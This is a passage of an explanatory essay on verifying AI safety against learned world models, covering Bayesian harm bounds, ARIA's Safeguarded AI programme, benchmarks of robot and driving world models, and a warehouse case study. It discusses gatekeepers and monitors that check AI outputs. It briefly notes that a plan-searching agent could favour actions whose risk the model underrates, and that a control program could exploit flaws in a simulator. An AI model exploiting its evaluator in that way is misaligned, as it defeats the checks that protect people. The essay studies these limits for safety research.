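One response is to make the world model deliberately pessimistic. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that fit the data equally well. One is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions can understate the probability of harm, because the incorrect theories may predict a lower probability than the correct one. Using the highest prediction avoids this, since the true probability cannot be higher.

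Since theories are not usually equally plausible, Bengio and colleagues weight them. For a proposed action x, they select the theory τ with the largest value of

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ)

The first factor is the probability of the theory given the data D, and the second is the probability of harm if the theory is true. They then use the selected theory's probability of harm as the limit. Here is an example with three theories:

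| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 20% | 0.018 |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The weighted average probability of harm is 2.8%, but the method selects theory B and gives a limit of 20%. This limit is high enough if A or B is true, but much too low if C is true. Bengio and colleagues proved that, with enough independent observations, the true theory eventually outweighs the others and the limit holds.

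The proof assumes that the true theory is among those considered and starts with a probability above zero. It also assumes that no two theories predict exactly the same data. That assumption can fail for an untried action, since two theories may make the same predictions about everything observed so far and differ only in what they predict that action would do.

The weather experiments show that a cautious committee would help when several rules about sea temperature and carbon dioxide fit the recent record equally well, because it could include them all and act on the one with the most worrying prediction. It would not help if every member failed in the same way, as the FourCastNet networks trained without strong storms did. Even their most pessimistic forecast for Hurricane Lee would have been falsely reassuring.

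A model can also be too cautious, since one that predicts harm from every action is safe but useless. Nora Ammann co-wrote the original proposal, and her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) suggests screening DNA by checking whether any protein it encodes could help a virus enter a human cell. This is much easier than predicting the course of a disease, but she acknowledges that it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

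### Arguments over verifying against a model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the problem from showing that the AI is safe to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather developers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar point about the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the program would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer.

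Ammann replies that a world model can be accurate without being exact. A prediction that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 45, and may be all the verifier needs. For people, whose behaviour is hard to predict, the model could specify a range of possible actions, and the verifier would check that the plan was safe for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

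Ammann's example of a useful learned model is a simulation, fitted to data, in which Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot. The simulation approximated the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, although nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error. Ammann suggests that a monitor could compare the simulation's predictions with what happens and switch to a simpler, safer controller when they diverge.

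In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds says that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This objection seems too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, and monitoring can check that. But monitoring only works if the discrepancy shows up before the harm is done. A robot that misses a ball can try again, but some mistakes do their harm before there is time to switch controllers.

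His better objection, about scope, is that advocates argue the proposal is feasible by pointing to closed, well-understood domains, but argue it is important by pointing to the dangers of advanced AI in general. Ammann accepts that the approach suits domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but does not think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

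Steve Omohundro, another co-author, thinks engineers should design systems to be easy to verify. For example, a DNA synthesiser could make only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. The verifier would then need a model of the machine but not of human biology, although the board would still have to judge which sequences are safe. In the comments on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, he also argues that physicists already know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena. Another commenter answers that nobody could work out from those laws alone how water freezes under pressure, because scientists need observations to find the right approximations. Climate modellers also need observations to find the right approximations for clouds.

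A third commenter doubts that verification can cover harm to the rest of the world even when everything involved is software. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in someone else's server. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of every system the program might affect.

### The change of direction at Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

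ARIA has since cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research in the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI was improving faster than he had expected, and that he thought it would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that research into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application.

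Ammann, now the director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

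ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, not to a failure to build good world models. But the changes move the programme towards problems that need less knowledge of the outside world, since software's behaviour follows from its code and the machine that runs it.

Climate and weather modelling remain on the list of possible later applications. For such subjects, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct. That would be a much weaker guarantee, because a weather model can pass every consistency test and still predict the wrong weather.

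## Whether learned world models of open environments could earn the trust given to weather models

Researchers have begun to test learned world models for robots and cars in some of the ways that forecasters test weather models. Many of these models take an image of a scene, and often a planned action, and generate video of what should happen next. A robot's control program can then act inside the generated video instead of in a real room. Some of the settings are nearly closed, such as a table with a few objects on it. A city street is an open environment, because nobody can list in advance everything that matters there and people react to one another.

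### Physical laws and known odds in generated video

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, measured whether generated videos obey simple physical relationships. In one task, someone throws a ball at 45° and it lands at the height from which it started. If v is the launch speed and g the acceleration of gravity, the ball rises to a height H and travels a distance R, where

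H = v²/4g,  R = v²/g

The ratio H/R is therefore 1/4 at any speed. A program can track the ball and check the ratio without knowing the scale of the scene.

Eight video models attempted 40 tasks of this kind, four times each. The best, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, averaged 58 out of 100. Animations drawn to obey the physical laws scored 98, so the measuring program gives high scores to correct physics, at least in clean pictures. All eight models scored above 93 on a task about water levels in connected vessels. In free fall, where the distance fallen should grow with the square of the time, they averaged 27, although the ball stayed visible and moved continuously in every video. At least 12 of those 27 points were for visual consistency, so the motion was worse than the score suggests. Most of the eight are general-purpose video generators, and a model trained on one robot's workspace might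 do better.

A world model used for safety also has to get probabilities right. Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *CaliBench*, tested this with dice, roulette wheels and other devices whose odds are known. They gave six video models the same starting images and generated 32 videos for each of nine scenes. Their measure of miscalibration is

TV = ½ × sum over outcomes of | share of videos − true probability |

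which is zero for a perfect match. If every throw of a die lands on the same face, TV is ½(5/6 + 5 × 1/6), or 0.83. Google's Veo 3.1 scored exactly this, because all 32 of its throws landed on one face.

Of the 44 combinations of model and scene with enough usable videos, 28 were significantly miscalibrated. The other 16 may not be calibrated either, since 32 videos can reveal only large errors. The video models show outcomes that could occur, but too few different ones, whereas weather models trained on squared error predict averages. Someone who ran 32 simulations of a robot's plan and saw no accident would learn little if the model kept generating the same future. Weather developers largely fixed the averaging problem by training on probabilistic scores, so the video models' lack of variety may come from their training rather than from a limitation of learned simulators in general.

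### Errors over long rollouts

World models, like weather models, feed their output back in as input, which makes their errors grow. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on videos of a robot arm pushing objects. With ordinary training on true previous frames, a measure of visible difference from the real video rose from 0.055 within the length of the training clips to 0.106 beyond it. The paper's method trains the model partly on its own imperfect output, much as weather developers train their models over several steps, and the measure rose only from 0.053 to 0.077.

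*HorizonDrive* (2026) reports similar progress for driving. Its image quality stayed stable over 19 successive segments of generated video, while an earlier method's got steadily worse. Stable images do not guarantee correct events, however, since a car can look sharp and still be in the wrong lane. *LongForcing* (2026) adds that short tests cannot reveal failures that first appear later. A model may pass every 20-second test and lose track of a pedestrian after 25 seconds, just as one climate emulator ran normally for five centuries before it shifted to a warmer climate.

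### Testing robots inside a learned model

Real trials of robots are slow and expensive, so developers would like to compare control programs inside a world model. Jeon and colleagues tried this with eight programs that other researchers had already tested on real robots. They ran 4,186 simulations, each starting from the first images of a real trial, and had a language model that can interpret images grade the resulting videos. The programs' average scores correlated with their real-world scores at 0.989, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for another world model, using six control programs with 90 matched sessions each.

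A high correlation between predicted and real success rates does not show that the predictions are accurate. If a world model overstated every control program's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement also depends on which programs researchers test, since a simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that some world models reversed the real ranking of two control programs when they used only two steps to refine each prediction.

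A more detailed test gave much worse results. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, compared seven world models with a conventional robot simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, using five control programs. They correlated each model's results with the simulator's on each task, then averaged across tasks. For success rates, the best world model's average correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.94 for a repeat run of the simulator. For the stage at which each program failed, no world model exceeded 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the repeat run.

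Averaging probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier correlations. Jeon and colleagues combined results from many tasks, so errors on individual tasks could cancel. A safety check usually concerns one plan, so the task-by-task figures are more relevant.

*WorldFailBench* also looked for small changes in a scene that make a robot fail. It selected 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a control program's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points.

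Across all pairs and models, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. That figure somewhat exaggerates the bias, because choosing pairs with large changes leaves more room to understate a change than to overstate it. But repeat runs of the conventional simulator reproduced the changes to within about 2 points on average, so chance does not explain the world models' errors.

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) changed the robot's actions instead of the scene. They kept the opening moves from recordings of successful attempts and altered the later ones, for example by making the gripper let go too early. They then ran the altered actions in a conventional simulator to see whether each attempt succeeded. The world model predicted success for about 80% of the 484 attempts that failed. It was no better than chance at distinguishing good actions from bad, since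 a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure only about half the time.

Further training on such altered attempts reduced the share of failures predicted to succeed, to 30% in one retrained model and an average of 38% over four. The model that reached 30% now scored a random success above a random failure 74% of the time. But it also wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful attempts, up from 31%, and it remained no better than chance on a separate set of longer tasks.

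With the number of failures held equal, training on altered attempts widened the gap between predicted scores for success and failure to 0.124, while training on failures from the robot's ordinary operation widened it to only 0.014. Clark and colleagues' climate emulators likewise improved once the training simulations varied carbon dioxide and sea temperature independently. In both cases, the model needed examples in which someone had deliberately changed the cause.

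### Simulated drivers

Driving simulators also have to predict people. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, finds no agreement on what "realistic" means here. It could mean that a simulator matches the statistics of real traffic, or that its drivers react plausibly to whatever the tested car does. A simulator could do the first without the second, for example by reproducing typical speeds and gaps between cars while its drivers ignore a car that cuts in front of them.

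Some simulators leave out the reactions of other road users. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), a world model generates the camera images while the other road users follow recorded paths, so they cannot brake for the car under test. A driving program made the same decision to go or stop on 99% of frames with the generated images as with the original ones. This is a useful check of the images, but it doesn't test how other drivers would react.

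*Making the World React Realistically* (2026) compares simulators whose drivers react to other vehicles with records of real drivers in 288 scenarios. In World Engine, a leading earlier model, drivers began to react at about the right time but roughly twice as hard as real drivers. Their median peak acceleration or braking was 4.7 metres per second squared, compared with 2.3 in the records. Drivers in another simulator slowed down in 73% of encounters, while real drivers did so in 46%. The average mismatch with real drivers was 85% smaller in the paper's own model than in World Engine.

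How hard other drivers brake can decide whether a manoeuvre is safe. A car travelling at 72 km/h stops in about 43 metres if it brakes steadily at 4.7 metres per second squared, but needs about 87 metres at 2.3. A driving program tested against drivers who brake at the higher rate could therefore learn to cut in with too little room for those who brake more gently.

*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's own simulator agreed better with tests on real vehicles, ranking six versions of the company's driving program in the same order for both hazardous lane changes and late braking. Six versions of one program are probably similar, though, so this is little evidence that the simulator would judge a very different program correctly. Traffic records have a related limit, because they show how people respond to the cars that were on the road at the time, and people may treat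 a new kind of self-driving car differently.

### Comparing open environments with weather

A record of forecasts is persuasive for weather models partly because weather is unusually convenient to forecast. Open environments differ from weather in several ways. More data or better instruments could narrow some of these differences, but others are differences in kind, and no amount of the same sort of evidence would support trust in the same way.

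The laws governing the air stay the same even as a changing climate alters how often different kinds of weather occur. Learned world models can rely on the same stability when they simulate physical objects, since boxes fall in the same way every year. Simulating people is different in kind, because the rules people follow can change. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967, existing records of how Swedish drivers behaved became misleading overnight.

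Meteorologists know most of the variables they need, although the AIFS weather model lacked a sea-ice input that mattered off Antarctica. On a street, a driver may brake because of a phone call or a ball rolling out from behind a van, and people do not know in advance which variables to measure. This is a difference in kind from weather modelling, but it becomes a difference of degree in a factory that admits only certain machines and trained staff.

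**Dense measurement.** Cameras and position trackers could cover a factory floor more thoroughly than weather stations cover the Earth, so the gap in measurement between open environments and weather is a matter of degree. People's intentions are harder to measure, but a model can sometimes infer hidden quantities from visible ones, as GraphDOP did with surface pressure.

**Frequent scoring.** A delivery robot can make and check thousands of short-term predictions a day, while an AI system that proposed new lending rules for a bank might wait ten years for a single result. This gap is also one of degree, but when consequences are slow it can be too large to close in practice.

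**Forecasts that do not alter the outcome.** Here the gap is one of kind. Suppose a side road delays drivers by 20 minutes if everyone takes it, and by proportionally less if fewer do. Before anyone publishes forecasts, 10% of drivers take the road and the delay is 2 minutes. A navigation app trained on that record predicts 2 minutes. If the share of drivers who then choose the road is 1 − d/20, where d is the predicted delay, 90% of them take it and the delay is 18 minutes. A forecast comes true only if

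d = 20 × (1 − d/20)

which gives d = 10. A forecaster who knows how drivers respond to forecasts can therefore still be right. But years of traffic data from before the app existed would not reveal that response.

Weather models have no adversary, but people can look for the weaknesses of a learned world model and exploit them. A thief might discover that a warehouse's model fails to recognise people carrying large boxes, and carry one every night. The model's past error rate would then be a poor guide to its future rate, so this gap is also a difference in kind rather than degree.

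Mechanics can check a simulated falling box as well as atmospheric physics can check a simulated storm, and often better, because it doesn't need a rough formula for clouds. No comparable independent theory exists for people. Psychology and economics describe many tendencies, but they don't provide equations for calculating what a crowd will do in an unprecedented situation. Hakim and Agrawal could propose running their artificial hurricane through a detailed physics-based model, but nobody could check an imagined bank run that way.

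### Reasons for optimism

In 2018, a similar list for weather forecasting might well have started with governing equations. Learned models without equations of motion have since beaten physics-based ones on many standard scores. Those models got some physics from their training data, but GraphDOP later learned a good deal from observations alone. People have therefore been wrong before about what a learned model needs, and some items on the list for open environments may also matter less than they seem to.

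Optimists can also argue that developers can improve world models quickly when they have better tests. Xu and colleagues found a serious fault in released models and reduced it without changing the models' design. Developers can repeat that process wherever they can easily stage failures and measure the results.

A model does not have to be reliable everywhere if it can withhold predictions where it is unreliable. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) describes a robot video model trained to output a confidence estimate for each part of the image. When the model wrongly drew a green object in the robot's gripper, it marked that part of the image as highly uncertain.

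In *DreamLedger*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) borrow from weather forecasting the idea of using past results to judge new predictions. Their program records every prediction that a robot relies on and later marks it right or wrong. It sorts these results by conditions, region and how far ahead each prediction was made. Before the robot relies on a new prediction, the program uses comparable past cases and signals from the model to estimate the probability that the prediction is right. If that probability is too low, the robot takes another look or plans less far ahead.

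The right cut-off depends on the costs. Relying on a prediction costs (1 − p) × F on average, where F is the cost of a failure, while taking another look costs L. Relying is therefore worthwhile only if

p > 1 − L/F

If a failure costs four times as much as a look, the robot should require a probability above 75%.

In simulated flights through indoor corridors, this system reduced the number of failed predictions that a drone relied on from about 50 to 19 per 20 flights. The drone reached its goal in 68% of flights with or without the system, and in none when it flew without any predictions. But relying on fewer bad predictions did not make the flights measurably safer, since the drone averaged 9.9 collisions per flight with the system and 9.1 without it.

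Refusing can also make a robot less likely to succeed. When Li and colleagues added obstacles to one part of a simpler simulated world, a robot with access to the record relied on 53% fewer failed predictions than one without it, but reached its goal in 29% of runs instead of 39%. In a separate test with a robot arm, they compared the system with one that refused equally often at random. The share of predictions that failed was 4.8 percentage points lower with the record, so the refusals were at least partly directed at predictions likely to fail.

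### Reasons for scepticism

The formula for the cut-off also shows why declining to predict does little about the rarest disasters. If a failure is a million times as bad as having to take another look, p must exceed 99.9999%. Establishing that from a record alone would take about three million comparable cases without a failure. Li and colleagues' program begins to use the record for a category after 25 cases, and even 25 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 11%. This is sensible when a mistake only delays a drone. When a mistake could kill many people, a system that applied the formula correctly would nearly always decline to predict.

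The record also covers only the actions the robot took. Li and colleagues checked predictions for actions the robot considered but did not take, and these failed more often than expected from the record. The difference was about 1 percentage point for the model with the most training data and 10 points for the one with the least, so a record can overstate reliability most for the least reliable models. An AI agent that searches for the best-looking plan would make this problem worse, because it would favour untried actions whose risks the model underestimates.

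Records of places full of people also go out of date. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. The cars' success can cause this change if people learn that the cars always stop for them.

Weather modellers also had a reanalysis, in which a physics-based model had filled the gaps between observations. No comparable model can reconstruct what was behind a parked van in an old traffic video, or what a pedestrian intended to do. A learned model could produce guesses, but developers would then be training the next model on those guesses without an independent theory for correcting them.

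GraphDOP weakens this last point, since it was not trained on a reanalysis. But air obeys the same laws everywhere, which helps a model apply what it learns about storms in one region to another. Driving customs differ between cities, so a model that has learned how pedestrians cross the road in Oslo may be wrong about Cairo.

Sceptics have the better argument about city streets, economies and other environments that nobody controls, but their argument is much weaker where an owner can decide who enters, what moves around and what gets measured.

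### A warehouse as an intermediate case

In a hypothetical warehouse, automated carts share the aisles with forklifts and staff. Before a cart crosses an aisle, a learned world model predicts whether its path will stay clear for the next five seconds. A separate laser scanner stops the cart if anything comes too close. The owner wants to know whether the carts can use the model to choose their routes.

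The system should store each prediction before the outcome is known and score it afterwards, with separate totals for different zones, levels of traffic and kinds of shift. Suppose the owner will accept at most one crossing in 1,000 where the model predicts a clear path and a person steps into it. By the 3/n rule, each category then needs about 3,000 crossings without such a failure. With 30 categories and 2,000 crossings a day, this would take 45 days if the crossings were spread evenly. A night shift in a rarely used zone might have only 10 crossings a day, so it would take 300 days, and the carts should not rely on the model there until then.

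The scanner can prevent a collision when the model's prediction is wrong. If the scanner misses one person in 10,000 and its errors are unrelated to the model's, both will fail about once in ten million crossings, or once in 14 years. But both may miss someone crouching behind a pallet. If the scanner missed one in 100 of the people the model missed, both would fail about every 50 days. The owner therefore needs to test the two safeguards together on difficult cases. Wang and colleagues make a related point, that the value of simulated tests as evidence depends on whether the evaluating model is sufficiently independent of the system it evaluates.

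**Perturbation tests.** Engineers can close an aisle and change one thing at a time, using dummies in place of people. They might move a pallet, double a cart's load, dim the lights or wet the floor, and compare what happens with what the model predicted. Mechanics provides an independent check on some of the answers. A cart that brakes with its wheels locked stops in a distance of

v² / (2μg)

where v is its speed and μ measures the grip of the floor. At 2 metres per second, the distance is about 0.5 metres if μ is 0.4 and 1 metre if a wet floor halves it. A model that predicted 0.6 metres on the wet floor would have the direction of the change right but would badly understate its size, which is the kind of error that the robot world models made.

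Many of the staged cases should end in failure, because a model trained mostly on successes may predict success whatever the cart does. Engineers should also retrain the model without the worst near misses on record and check whether it still predicts them. The FourCastNet networks failed the same test on strong hurricanes.

Tests with people need more care, so volunteers could walk the aisles behind a barrier, or with the carts limited to walking pace, while the carts approach at different angles or hesitate. The engineers should repeat these trials every few months because staff who have learned that the carts always stop may pay less attention to them. The model's earlier record would then make its predictions look safer than they are.

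Passing these tests would justify letting the model choose between routes up to five seconds ahead, in the zones and conditions where it has a record. It would not justify removing the scanner or letting the model overrule it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) argues for such limits by tying every claim that a robot is trustworthy to a particular system, task, environment and body of evidence. The record should no longer count when any of these changes materially, for example when the owner installs new shelves or updates the carts' software.

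New routing plans need a stricter rule than new journeys on familiar routes. Delgrange discusses a method that keeps a set of world models that are all consistent with the data collected so far, and accepts a new plan only if it is an improvement in every model. In the warehouse, this would exclude a shortcut that looked safe in one model and dangerous in another, but the method would fail if all the models omitted the same forklifts.

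The carts also need a safe fallback for when the model gives no prediction. Slowing down or stopping will usually work in an aisle, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that this is not always safe, because a robot may be balancing or carrying a load. A heavily loaded cart on a ramp might need to reach level ground before stopping, and engineers would have to test that manoeuvre too.

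Even a good record would not show that the model could be trusted if someone fed it false camera images, so the owner would have to protect the cameras and network by other means. The record also would not show how well the model predicts the street outside. If the owner wanted the carts to deliver to a shop across the road, they would meet children, cyclists and drivers who had never seen one of the carts before, and the owner would have to build a new record for the model there.
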